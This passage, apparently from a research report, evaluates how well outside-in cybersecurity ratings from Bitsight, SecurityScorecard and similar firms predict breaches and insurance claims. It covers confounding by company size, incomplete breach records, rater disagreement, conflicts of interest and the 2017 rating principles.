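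The analysis compared each hospital with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as its location. It also adjusted for changes that affected all hospitals in a given year. Each additional rating point was associated with 0.6 per cent lower odds of a breach, where odds are the probability of a breach divided by the probability of none. Over 100 points, this compounds to about 45 per cent lower odds. For a hospital with a 1 per cent risk, a rating 100 points higher would correspond to a risk of roughly 0.55 per cent. This difference is large enough to matter, and hospital size is a less plausible explanation for it than for the result of Liu and colleagues.

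The estimate is imprecise, however. Choi and Johnson put the yearly probability of a breach at 38 per cent for a hospital rated 400, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 74 per cent. From a rating of 450 upwards, the interval includes zero. The average rating was 630, so the estimated risk is distinguishable from zero only for extremely low-rated hospitals. The paper's summary gives a range of 14 to 33 per cent for low-rated hospitals, while its main text gives 38 to 49 per cent. Neither range applies to an ordinary hospital, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample in which 44 per cent of the hospitals had a breach. Of the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from, about 5 per cent had a breach over the whole period.

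Many reported hospital breaches also involve lost or stolen equipment, or staff who look at records without permission. A port scan can't detect a lost laptop, so a relation between ratings and such breaches supports the idea that poorly rated hospitals are careless in general. It is weaker evidence that well-rated hospitals resist hackers. The paper discloses that Johnson had advised Bitsight in its early years and held options in the company. Bitsight supplied the ratings but no money.

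Hu and colleagues asked how much ratings add to what a buyer already knows. They studied all 38,345 companies in Bitsight's database from health care, oil and gas, and retail. Over three years, 3.29 per cent had a recorded breach. They trained three models. The first used only each company's sector and number of employees, the second added Bitsight's scores, and the third also included information about the company's digital suppliers.

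They judged the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen victim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and a perfect model would score 100 per cent.

| Information in the model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sector and number of employees | 76.5% | 76.1–76.8% |
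| The same, plus Bitsight's scores | 77.8% | 77.3–78.2% |
| The same, plus suppliers' scores and the structure of the supply chain | 78.8% | 78.4–79.3% |

Bitsight's scores therefore improved the ranking by 1.3 percentage points. The gain is statistically reliable but small, and most of the predictive power came from two facts that anyone can look up. Adding the scores made no noticeable difference to how many victims the models found among the companies they ranked most at risk, which are the ones a buyer would most want to identify.

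The comparison may understate the value of ratings in a common situation, when a buyer must choose between two similar companies. If both are retailers of the same size, sector and size don't help the buyer choose, so the rating could be the only useful information. An AUC for all 38,345 companies does not measure how well ratings work within such pairs. It does show that comparing breach rates between well-rated and badly rated companies can mislead if the comparison ignores size and sector.

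Information about suppliers added another percentage point. Some of the small companies whose estimated risk rose most had 100 employees or fewer but unusually large supplier networks. Hu and colleagues think attackers may enter through suppliers, but acknowledge that a long list of suppliers may simply indicate complicated systems.

### Newer models and a repeat of the first

Two recent preprints revisit the 2015 forecast. In the first, *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025), Sarabi, Karir and Liu, who also co-wrote the original, argue that scans of internet addresses miss millions of small companies that rent their servers and have no addresses of their own, so they examined websites instead. Their software visits up to a few dozen pages of a company's site and lists the technologies it recognises, such as the page-editing system, advertising trackers and bot protection. It found 55 technologies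 on the site of the genetics company 23andMe.

The model was trained on 817 victims in the VERIS database, 931 ransomware victims and 3,971 websites without a known incident. Its AUC was 92.3 per cent for the VERIS victims and 86.7 per cent for the ransomware victims. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it identified 78 per cent of the VERIS victims and 60.5 per cent of the ransomware victims.

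These figures come from an easier test than a forecast. Sarabi and colleagues took the victims from incident reports and visited their websites after the attacks, so their main test shows that victims' sites differ from others, but not that they differed before the attacks. They took the non-victims from a list of popular websites and kept only those with a privacy policy, but did not apply that condition to the victims. The main model also did not account for company size, although large companies probably use more marketing and analytics tools.

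The AUC fell to 79.3 per cent when the model was trained on the VERIS cases and tested on ransomware victims, and to 84.9 per cent when the groups were swapped. Both groups consist largely of victims of ordinary cybercrime, so it would be risky to assume that a model trained on either could identify the targets of espionage.

The second preprint is the closest thing to an independent repeat of the 2015 test. In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 2015 predictor as closely as they could and applied it to a University of Maryland database with more than 15,700 incidents. The rebuilt predictor had an AUC of 77.5 per cent using network measurements alone. The original caught 90 per cent of victims with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, which implies an AUC of at least about 90 per cent.

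The drop does not prove that the original result was a fluke, because the repeat was less precise in several ways. Liu and colleagues matched victims to addresses by hand. Fesenko and colleagues had too many victims to do that, so they used software, which was right in 133 of the 148 matches they checked. At least four of the eleven original blacklists had shut down, so they used a larger collection instead. Their configuration data came from December 2024, while the incident records start in 2014, so for older incidents the two may describe different networks. Dates were also a problem, since the researchers had to correct 4,700 of them by a median of 25 days, a large shift when the forecast covers only 30 days. Still, raters also have to work at large scale with automated matching and changing data sources, so 77.5 per cent may be closer to what such measurements achieve in practice.

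Fesenko and colleagues tried to account for attackers' motives, which network measurements omit. They gave a language model news articles and podcast transcripts about each organisation, its sector and its country, and trained a classifier on the output. The classifier reached an AUC of 71.4 per cent with news alone and 81.3 per cent with news and network measurements combined, 3.8 points more than with network measurements alone. The improvement suggests that information about who has reason to attack an organisation complements information about its defences. Part of the gain may arise because journalists write more about prominent organisations, whose incidents are also more likely to reach a database built from press reports.

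### Breaches missing from the records

All the studies that use breach reports rely on incomplete records, and the effect on their results depends on which breaches are missing. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) points out that incident databases also label events inconsistently, which makes even disclosed incidents hard to compare.

If unreported breaches are missing from the data at random, a forecast looks less accurate than it is. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, another 100 suffered a breach that nobody reported, besides the 100 reported victims. A model that catches 90 per cent of both groups would flag 180 victims, but the researchers would record 90 of them as false alarms. The true share of victims among the 1,080 flagged organisations would be 17 per cent instead of the recorded 8.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on training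 by relabelling some victims as non-victims at random, and found no loss of accuracy. They drew the non-victims in their training sample from a pool of millions, so the sample rarely included a mislabelled one.

In practice, breaches are not missing from the records at random, and this can bias the results in either direction. For example, 1,000 careful companies might have 20 breaches while 1,000 careless ones have 60, three times as many. Careful companies also monitor their networks better. If they discover 16 of their 20 breaches and the careless companies discover only 18 of their 60, the two groups will have almost the same number of recorded breaches, and a rating that correctly separates them will look useless.

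The opposite error can arise just as easily. Suppose each group suffers 40 breaches. Careless companies attract criminals who deface websites or demand ransoms, so 30 of their breaches become known. Careful companies attract patient intruders who copy files and leave quietly, so only 10 of theirs become known. Careless companies would then appear to have three times the risk, although the true risk is equal. A model trained on these records would predict which breaches become public, and its makers could not discover the mistake from the same records.

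Differences in disclosure rules have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues found that being a hospital or other health care provider was among the strongest predictors of a breach, and they acknowledge that the sector's reporting duties may be one reason. The yearly share of companies with a recorded breach also rose by half over the three years they studied, which could reflect more breaches or better reporting. Edwards and colleagues avoid relying on disclosure by counting infections, but an infection still has to be detected to be counted.

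New reporting laws will fill only some of these gaps. Fesenko and colleagues describe European rules that cover the loss of personal data, and American rules that cover ransom payments and incidents that substantially affect public safety or financial markets. A company that loses a research method or a design, but no customer records, may not have to report the loss under these rules.

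## Tests by rating companies, brokers and insurers

Insurers learn of many incidents that never reach a public database, because clients must report a loss to have it covered. Raters have compared their scores with insurance claims and public breach records, and they cite the results as proof that the scores work. The studies report large differences between well-rated and badly rated companies. But most of them come from companies that sell ratings or partner with a rater, so the studies' designs matter as much as their results.

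### What the studies compared

Bitsight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies in 22 industries with 2,671 publicly disclosed breaches over two years, using a list from Advisen, an insurance consultancy. Companies rated 400 or lower, which are rare, were five times as likely to have had a breach as those rated 700 or higher. In its datasheet, Bitsight calls its ratings the only ones "proven to indicate the risk of a publicly disclosed breach". The datasheet doesn't state how many breaches each group had or whether the ratings predated the breaches, and it mentions no adjustment for company size.

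Bitsight also cites an analysis of its ratings by Verisk, an insurance data company. Verisk put the probability of a breach at less than 1 per cent for organisations rated 700 or more, and at nearly 3 per cent for those rated below 500.

A more detailed study is Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, from October 2022. Marsh McLennan owns one of the largest insurance brokers. It received ratings for 365,000 organisations from Bitsight and matched them with clients that had bought cyber insurance through it. This left about 12,000 organisations and, because some were observed for several years, almost 16,000 company-years. Marsh McLennan counted the malicious attacks from 2018 to 2021 that led to a claim or a notice to an insurer. The rate was 2.35 per cent, which implies only about 375 incidents. Intelligent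 Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) mentioned the 365,000 organisations but not the 12,000.

Marsh McLennan compared each company's Bitsight rating at the start of a year with its incidents during that year. Companies rated between 300 and 500 had 4.8 times as many incidents as those rated 750 or more. The ratio was 3.2 for ratings from 500 to 650, 1.5 from 650 to 700 and 1.1 from 700 to 750. The overall rating and 13 risk vectors correlated reliably with incidents. The overall rating had the fifth-strongest correlation, behind slow patching, outdated desktop software, potentially unwanted programs and outdated mobile software. Bitsight gave those four little weight at the time.

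Caro Rincon and Ordóñez (2023) followed 2,571 listed companies from 2015 to 2023 in *The impact of cyber security management practices*, a study for Moody's Analytics. The fifth of companies with the lowest Bitsight ratings had 2.6 times as many reported incidents as the fifth with the highest. Bitsight supplied both the ratings and the list of incidents.

*Scanning the Horizon* (2024), by Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, tests individual measurements instead of a rater's finished score. It covers more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and over 1,000 claims above a minimum size. Gallagher Re trained its own model on Bitsight's data and did not show Bitsight the claims. Using only Bitsight's outside measurements, the model ranked the companies by risk, and the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the best fifth.

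SecurityScorecard reports by far the largest ratio. According to Sohval, an organisation with an F is 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as one with an A. He excluded breaches caused by employee theft, stolen laptops and accidental disclosure. He also reports that changing the weights in the scoring formula raised the ratio by 79 per cent, so it must have been about 7.7 before the change.

### From relative to absolute risk

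All of these ratios are relative risks, meaning the breach rate in one group divided by the rate in another. A relative risk doesn't reveal how common breaches are in either group, but Verisk's figures do. For 1,000 companies in each group, they imply roughly the following:

| Bitsight rating | Companies with a breach | Companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | fewer than 10 | more than 990 |
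| Below 500 | nearly 30 | about 970 |

The badly rated companies had about three times the breach risk of the highly rated ones, but about 97 in 100 badly rated companies had no recorded breach. If the difference in risk is about two percentage points, a buyer would have to replace 50 of the worst-rated suppliers with highly rated ones to avoid one breach on average.

Marsh McLennan does not give an absolute incident rate for each band, but its figures imply an upper limit for the lowest band. Companies rated 750 or more had the lowest rate, which must have been below the average of 2.35 per cent. The lowest band's rate was 4.8 times the rate for those companies, so it was below 11.3 per cent. This means that at least 88 in 100 of the worst-rated companies had no incident on record in any one year.

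Even at SecurityScorecard's ratio, most organisations with an F would not suffer a breach in a given year. Sohval doesn't publish the risk for an A, but assuming it is 0.5 per cent a year, the risk for an F would be 13.8 times that, or 6.9 per cent, and about 93 in 100 organisations with an F would have no breach that year.

Ratings separate companies poorly at the top of the scale. In Marsh McLennan's study, companies rated from 700 to 750 had barely more incidents than those rated higher. Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) found that outside data picked out the worst fifth of companies but could hardly distinguish between the other four fifths. The 2024 study confirmed this, finding that companies with excellent visible security made about as many claims as those with good visible security. Outside-in ratings are therefore better for detecting poor security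 than for certifying excellent security.

### One open login page against the whole score

Some insurers have measured the risk associated with a single exposure. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer, analysed claims from more than 100,000 policyholders in 2025. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that companies with a virtual private network (VPN) login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. A VPN lets employees connect to the company's network from elsewhere. For remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from a distance, the figure was three to eight times.

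These ratios are about as large as most of those for complete ratings:

| Comparison | Relative risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop open to the internet, against not open | 3 to 8 | Help Net Security, on Coalition's claims |
| VPN login page open to the internet, against not open | 3 to 4 | Help Net Security, on Coalition's claims |
| Bitsight rating of 300 to 500, against 750 or more | 4.8 | Marsh McLennan |
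| Worst fifth against best fifth, by outside measurements | 3.17 | Gallagher Re |
| Bitsight rating below 500, against 700 or more | about 3 | Verisk, cited by Bitsight |
| Lowest fifth of Bitsight ratings, against highest | 2.6 | Caro Rincon and Ordóñez |

The comparison favours the complete ratings, because those studies compared the worst-rated companies with the best and left out the middle, while Coalition compared everyone who had the exposure with everyone who didn't. A single exposure can predict so well because attackers often get in through it. A login page, for example, lets them try stolen passwords or exploit a flaw in the device.

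Claims from At-Bay, another cyber insurer, also point to remote access. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, attackers entered through remote access services in 87 per cent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. VPNs accounted for 73 per cent of the ransomware cases in which investigators could identify the way in, up from 38 per cent in 2023. In a statement carried in WindPress' *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025*, At-Bay concluded that using a specific type of network appliance affected a company's ransomware risk more than its industry, size or security budget did. The percentages alone can't support this, because they cover only victims. A fair comparison would also require data on how many clients without a claim used the same appliances.

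Corvus, a third insurer, came closer to such a comparison. Gallagher Re reports that Corvus found organisations with a high-risk VPN were three times as likely to have a security incident as those with no VPN, and five times as likely as those with a low-risk one. Both groups in the second comparison had a VPN, so the need for remote access can't explain the difference.

Companies with many remote workers may also be larger, and insurers have a commercial reason to publicise dangers that they help clients fix. The exact ratios are uncertain, but a buyer who knows only a supplier's overall grade could still miss the most useful fact behind it.

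### Company size

Large companies suffer more recorded incidents than small ones, whatever their ratings. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* reports that, in Coalition's data, 5.72 per cent of businesses with more than 100 million dollars in revenue made a claim, compared with 1.21 per cent of those with less than 25 million. The ratio of 4.7 is about the same as the one Marsh McLennan found between companies with the worst and best Bitsight ratings.

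Marsh McLennan found an even larger effect of size when it studied SecurityScorecard's data. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, published in 2023, gives these incident rates:

| Annual revenue | Companies | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 8,092 | 1.6% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 3,062 | 7% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 559 | 9.3% |
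| Over $1 billion | 955 | 9.9% |

IHS Markit found that large companies tend to have lower Bitsight ratings. In developed European markets, companies worth more than $5 billion averaged 605, compared with 667 for those worth less than $1 billion. Part of the link between low ratings and breaches could therefore be due to company size.

An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose every small company has a 1.6 per cent risk of an incident and every large one a 9.9 per cent risk, whatever its rating. Of 1,000 well-rated companies, 900 are small and 100 are large, so about 24 have an incident. Of 1,000 badly rated companies, 500 are small and 500 are large, so about 58 have one. The badly rated group has 2.4 times as many incidents, close to the 2.6 that Caro Rincon and Ordóñez found, although the rating adds nothing once a buyer knows a company's size.

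Company size probably doesn't explain the whole relation between ratings and incidents. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez still report a strong relation in an equation that includes size and industry, though the ratio of 2.6 comes from the raw comparison. When Marsh McLennan looked at the four revenue groups separately, at least one SecurityScorecard measure remained predictive in three of them. In the fourth, made up of the 559 companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, it found only statistical noise.

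Sohval matched organisations by size when he set the weights, but for the final calculation of the 13.8 ratio he took the unbreached organisations from a list of more than 500,000 that SecurityScorecard's customers follow. He doesn't say whether he matched those by size. If he didn't, the ratio may partly reflect differences in size.

Gallagher Re's model shows that outside measurements can reflect a company's size. Revenue was its best predictor of claims, and the second best was the number of internet addresses a company had. An address count is a poor measure of how carefully anyone looks after the machines at those addresses, so the ratio of 3.17 probably doesn't measure carelessness alone. When Gallagher Re added revenue, industry and other basic facts, the ratio rose to 6.93. Its models also ranked companies better with both kinds of information than with basic facts alone, so outside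 measurements do add something, in line with the small gain that Hu and colleagues found.

One of Gallagher Re's predictors was whether Bitsight's staff had checked a company's address map by hand. At every level of revenue, companies with hand-checked maps made more claims than those mapped only by software. This is a side effect of how Bitsight works, since checking a map can't make a company less secure. A plausible explanation is that Bitsight takes more care over companies that many customers ask about, and that attackers are interested in the same companies.

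### Old breaches and new attacks

Marsh McLennan used ratings from the start of each year, so a breach could not lower the rating that was supposed to predict it. But a breach in 2018 could still lower a company's rating at the start of 2019. If past victims are more likely to be breached again, the rating would predict breaches partly from the company's record of them. That is useful to an insurer, but it isn't evidence that scans reveal weak defences.

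Sohval had to estimate when each breach happened, so he took the midpoint between its reported start and end and subtracted 90 days for the usual delay in discovery. He then averaged the organisation's measurements from four weeks before that date to four weeks after it. Some of the measurements may therefore have been taken after attackers had entered the network.

He also used breaches from the same period, 2019 to mid-2023, both to set the weights and to test them. Weights chosen to fit one set of breaches will usually fit new ones less well. The data covered more than 33,000 organisations and about 200 types of measurement, so chance patterns are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But only a test on later breaches would show how much of it lasts.

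Gallagher Re tested its 2023 model more strictly. It trained the model on 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and no company appeared in both parts. This guards against chance patterns in the training data, but it does not show whether the model would still work if attackers changed their methods, because both parts came from the same 18 months.

Those changes can be quick. In the 2023 study, botnet infections added nothing to the forecast of claims, although Gallagher Re suggests they might have been valuable in 2016 and 2017, when attackers relied on botnets more. In the 2024 study, open ports had become less important and mobile app security more important. Raters therefore have to keep adjusting their weights, but each adjustment makes earlier tests less relevant. Bitsight planned to use Marsh McLennan's results to revise its rating, so the same claims can't serve as an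 independent test of the revised version. Bitsight changed the weights again in July 2026, after all of these studies.

### Who ran the tests

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard designed their own comparisons and use the results to sell ratings. Several of the outside analysts also had ties to the rater whose data they studied:

- SecurityScorecard (2022) announced a collaboration with Marsh McLennan the year before their joint study appeared.
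- AIR Worldwide, the former name under which Verisk did its analysis, worked with Bitsight to build a model of cyber risk.
- Gallagher Re became Bitsight's partner, as Intelligent Insurer's *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights* reports.
- Moody's, in *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics*, describes a strategic partnership with Bitsight.

These ties affect which results reach the public, since a rater has little reason to promote a study in which its scores perform poorly. The ties don't show that anyone manipulated a result. Marsh McLennan's paper also advises companies, insurers and investors on how to use Bitsight's product, which is unusual for an independent test.

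Brokers and insurers can reply that they hold private claims data that academics lack, and that mistakes cost them money. Marsh McLennan chose its own method, according to Intelligent Insurer, and did not share its claims data with Bitsight. It also reported that four components of the rating did better than the rating itself. Gallagher Re found that raters' overall scores were inconsistent and often gave most weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. These findings don't help to sell ratings, which makes the positive results from the same studies more credible.

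The argument about losing money applies more to insurers, which lose money when they misjudge a client, than to brokers, which mainly risk their reputation and future business. How insurers use ratings is therefore informative. In Gallagher Re's 2023 survey, 32 of 34 insurers used outside scans, and 23 used them in deciding whom to cover. Very few used them directly to set prices. A growing minority were replacing the overall score with specific findings, and some refused to cover a company with remote desktop software open to the internet. These practices fit the evidence that scans identify the worst risks but reveal little about the rest.

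Gallagher Re estimates that insurers could have lowered their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, by about 16 per cent if they had refused the worst fifth of companies in its study. Insurers don't need accurate forecasts for individual companies to make this saving, because refusing a group saves money if its total claims would have exceeded its premiums.

Insurance claims are also incomplete. Clients report losses that their policies cover, so the records are most complete for ransom demands, business interruptions and fraud. At Coalition, 27 per cent of claims in 2025 were for funds transfer fraud, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money. A company won't file a claim if it never notices an intruder copying its research.

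## Do raters agree, and how do rated companies respond?

Researchers can also test ratings without breach records by comparing the grades that several raters give the same organisation. If two raters look at the same public systems and reach different grades, at least one is not measuring what the buyer thinks it is. A supplier could then win a contract with one customer and lose one with another only because the customers use different raters. But agreement would prove little, because raters that all miss the same things, such as the layout of internal networks, can agree on a wrong grade.

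### One university, four scores

In *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (2021), Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues asked ten companies to grade their own university, the University at Albany in New York State. Four did so for free, and the others wanted a fee first. The researchers compared the four scores by dividing each by the highest score possible. The table also shows each score measured from the bottom of its scale.

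| Rater | Score | Share of the maximum | Position between lowest and highest possible score | Rater's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 (scale 300–850) | 57% | 33% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 (scale 250–900) | 60–63% | 45–49% | Basic, bottom 30% of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 (scale 1–10) | 68% | 64% | Bottom 20% of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 (out of 100) | 80% | 80% | B |

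Dividing each score by its scale's maximum makes the raters seem to agree more than they do, because even an organisation with the lowest possible FICO score would get 35 per cent. Measured from the bottom of each scale, the scores span 47 percentage points instead of 23.

The raters agreed more closely on whether Albany was a poor risk than on its exact score. The three outside-in raters, FICO, Bitsight and RiskRecon, all considered the university weak, and Bitsight and RiskRecon placed it near the bottom of its sector. ComplyScore disagreed, but it gave only a preliminary score, and it normally relies on questionnaires and documents from the company it assesses.

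The raters gave different reasons for those answers. Bitsight and RiskRecon both criticised the university's websites, which RiskRecon gave 2.2 out of 10. But Bitsight also reported signs of spam and botnet infections, while RiskRecon gave full marks for the absence of current compromises and ComplyScore recorded no infections in the past twelve months. These findings conflict unless the raters attributed different machines to the university. Each rater also sees only the botnets that its own sources cover. Keskin and colleagues attribute the divergence largely to differences in methods, private data and the choice of risk factors, and they call for common standards.

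Scores for a single organisation cannot show how serious the divergence is. If one rater scored every organisation 20 points lower than another but ranked them in the same order, the two would be equally useful for choosing between suppliers. If they ranked the organisations differently, at least one would be leading its customers to the wrong supplier. Albany's scores are compatible with either case, and telling the two apart would require the same raters to grade many organisations. Keskin and colleagues ask for such a study themselves. Five years later, Hanad and colleagues relied on the Albany paper as their evidence that raters disagree, and described it as a comparison of several organisations.

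### Where the differences arise

Raters can differ in what they find, even before they weight the findings. CyberCompare, which buys security products for its clients, asked several vendors to scan a test domain that it ran itself, so it could check which findings were true. An outside researcher usually cannot do this. Its table covers eight products, including those of Bitsight, Black Kite, RiskRecon and SecurityScorecard, and lists 21 example issues.

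CyberCompare confirmed 18 of the issues as real. On average, two or three of the eight products reported each real issue. None appeared in all eight products' results, and seven appeared in only one. Six products reported that the domain had no SPF record, one of the protections against forged email, but only three reported that the DMARC record was missing too. Only three reported known vulnerabilities in the web server's software. Two further findings, each from a single product, were false.

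These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The scans ran at different times, and a vendor may notice a fault but consider it too trivial to report. Differences in the checks used probably explain much of the remaining disagreement, and they also affect scores within a single platform. But a missing DMARC record and a vulnerable web server are objective faults, and most of the products failed to report each one.

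Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran a larger trial of products that, like raters, map and scan an organisation's public systems. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025) describes 35 trials of ten such products at 27 organisations, totalling about 900 days of use. Most products started from a list of domains or addresses supplied by the customer, but some started from the organisation's name. Most searched public certificate logs for further domains, some also compared registration records, and a few scanned the whole internet for names that led to known addresses. One provider called this work a commodity, while another claimed that nobody did it better. Products that search so differently will probably find different systems, but NCSC did not measure how often they did. Few organisations tried more than one product, and NCSC considered its sample too small to compare features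 statistically.

Even raters that find the same flaw may disagree about how bad it is. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four public systems for scoring software vulnerabilities, after sorting their scores into bands. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two systems always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was close to zero for every pair. Some disagreement is expected, because some of the systems score how much damage a flaw could do and others score how likely attackers are to use it. A rater still has to choose among these systems, or invent its own, before it can decide how many points to deduct for a flaw.

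Two accurate measures of the same organisation can also disagree because they measure different things. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) compared how much abuse, such as phishing sites, each hosting company had on its network with how long the abuse stayed online. The correlation was only 0.38, because some companies attracted a lot of abuse but removed it quickly. A buyer would want to know both facts, but a single grade combines them, so two raters that weight them differently can rank the same companies differently without either being wrong.

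### Why a signal is only indirect evidence of risk

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a systematic review of research that measures cyber risk, explain why such choices matter. They model harm as the result of latent factors, which nobody can observe directly, including an organisation's security, the threat it faces and its exposure, meaning how much it has that attackers could reach. Researchers can observe only indicators, which reflect a latent factor as a fever reflects an infection. As Hanad and colleagues summarise the argument, observable signals can be useful, but their link to cyber risk is indirect and depends heavily on how the measurement is designed.

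A study that does not account for threat and exposure can get the effect of security backwards. Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can associate installing updates, or spending more on security, with more compromises. In a hypothetical example, attackers want to break into 100 companies and have little interest in another 100, and updating promptly halves the risk in both groups.

| Group | Companies | Risk of a breach | Expected breaches |
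|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, prompt updates | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Attractive, slow updates | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Unattractive, prompt updates | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Unattractive, slow updates | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |

The 100 companies that update promptly suffer 8.2 breaches, while the 100 that update slowly suffer 5.6. Updating looks harmful because the companies under attack have learned to update promptly. Woods and Böhme find that security indicators do help explain which companies are compromised once a study accounts for threat and exposure, especially if it uses several indicators. That supports the raters' practice of combining many signals. But a rating is less informative about companies that face unusual threats, because a port scan doesn't show who wants to break in.

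Exposure can matter far more than other factors. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that updates part of this work, cites research on web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse. Dozens of security indicators explained another 3 per cent, or about a tenth of what was left.

The same review gives an example of an indicator that correlates with a result it could hardly have caused. Among ransomware victims, 69 per cent of those with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does nothing to restore encrypted files, so the review suggests that organisations careful enough to use it also prepare better for recovery. Forcing a careless company to adopt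 it would not give that company working backups. Many of the signals that raters score likewise correlate with good security without causing it, which becomes a problem once companies start trying to raise their scores.

### Real repairs and cosmetic ones

Outside findings do lead to repairs. In the NCSC trial, one organisation learned that several old websites it thought it had shut down were still running, and took them down. Another discovered domains missing from its list after the product found its branding on a forgotten recruitment site. A third used automatic screenshots to find a fault in a service that should have looked different to outsiders. CyberCompare also closed some of the gaps that its test revealed. But these organisations had volunteered to examine their own systems, and no customer was threatening to drop them over a grade. Their experience shows that the findings are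 useful, but it does not show how companies behave when they want a better score.

A company can also fix a reported fault without fixing its cause. In April 2018, Krebs on Security reported an expired certificate on the website where consumers could freeze their credit files with Equifax, an American credit bureau. Equifax took two weeks to replace it. A week later, Krebs on Security found another expired certificate on a portal that Equifax ran for a second bureau. Replacing the first certificate would have removed a mark against Equifax, but the company evidently still let certificates expire, which was the habit the mark was supposed to reveal.

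Direct evidence that companies fix only what raters score is mostly anecdotal. An anonymous reader of Krebs on Security who worked in corporate security complained of spending "a stupid amount of time" on SecurityScorecard's findings to make the company look good to others, while internal problems that the rater could not see remained. One comment doesn't show how common this is, but companies have a clear incentive to do it because customers see the score and not the internal network.

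Some repairs that raise a score are also cheap. Hanad and colleagues used their model of one platform's email score to estimate how much particular repairs would raise it. Introducing DMARC raised the predicted score by an average of 9.7 points out of 100 across 51 eligible cases, and introducing SPF raised it by 10.1 across eight. The predictions were rough, with average errors of 8.2 points for DMARC and 15 for SPF. Both measures improve security, but neither would stop an intruder who already had an employee's password.

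The platform wants such a model because exact answers would reveal its formula. If a company could ask how much each possible repair would raise its grade, it would soon learn which repairs raised it most. Keeping the formula secret makes this harder, but it also prevents honest companies from understanding their grades.

Choi and Johnson's hospital study found that a hospital's odds of a breach were lower when its own rating was higher. This is somewhat reassuring, because the relation should not have appeared if hospitals had raised their ratings only through cosmetic changes. But the study ended in 2019, and the pressure to look good may have grown as more customers and insurers came to use ratings.

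### Disputes and the 2017 principles

A rated company can also raise its score by persuading the rater that a faulty server belongs to someone else. Because attribution errors are common enough to matter, raters need a way to correct them. In June 2017, as Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017) reported, more than two dozen American companies agreed on shared rules that would help them to understand their ratings and challenge them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017) lists among its supporters both rated companies, such as JPMorgan Chase and Home Depot, and the raters Bitsight, FICO, RiskRecon and SecurityScorecard. It has six parts:

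- **Transparency:** raters explain their methods and data sufficiently, and any rated organisation can see its own rating and the data that change it.
- **Dispute, correction and appeal:** an organisation can challenge its rating and supply corrections. The rater marks the rating as disputed until it settles the matter.
- **Accuracy and validation:** ratings rest on data or carry a label as expert opinion, and raters publish evidence that their models work.
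- **Model governance:** raters give notice before they change their methods, and explain the likely effect on existing ratings.
- **Independence:** buying or not buying from a rater has no direct effect on an organisation's rating.
- **Confidentiality:** raters protect what companies disclose during a dispute and don't publicise individual ratings.

SecurityScorecard says that under these principles users must be able to verify which addresses it assigns to a company and what it found there. This is a real safeguard, and checking can also support the rater's findings. One reader of Krebs on Security described a demonstration in which the reader's company rejected several addresses that a rater had listed. The company was glad to learn that the official registry still recorded them as its own.

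The principles set no deadline for settling a dispute and name nobody to enforce the rules. They also don't ask raters to publish how many disputes they receive, how many they uphold, or how often a score rises because the rater corrected an error rather than because the company fixed a problem. Raters presumably have these records, which would show better than anecdotes whether companies mostly fix their systems or dispute their ratings. The confidentiality rule protects companies from public shaming but makes independent comparisons harder, because researchers can't simply collect several raters' grades for many companies.

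### From grades to findings

Buyers may be losing interest in the grade. Forrester, a market research firm that evaluates the raters, predicts in *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (June 2026) that ratings will lose influence as buyers turn to the information underneath them. In 2021, the report's analyst judged that the products supplied plenty of data but could not turn it into action. By 2026, customers and vendors told the analyst that they were looking beyond the rating to how the data could reduce risk. Customers now use the products mainly to manage suppliers, and much less to monitor their own systems. Forrester also found that few vendors use AI agents to check whether a supplier has fixed a fault.

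The forecast comes from interviews, and Forrester sells advice on the changes it predicts. But some insurers already ignore the overall score and refuse companies that expose a particular service, which fits the forecast. Using individual findings instead of scores would also remove one source of disagreement, since a buyer told that a supplier's web server has a known vulnerability doesn't need to know how many points the rater deducted for it. The buyer would still depend on the rater to notice the vulnerability, and only three of the eight products in CyberCompare's test reported it.

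## What was visible from outside before known state intrusions

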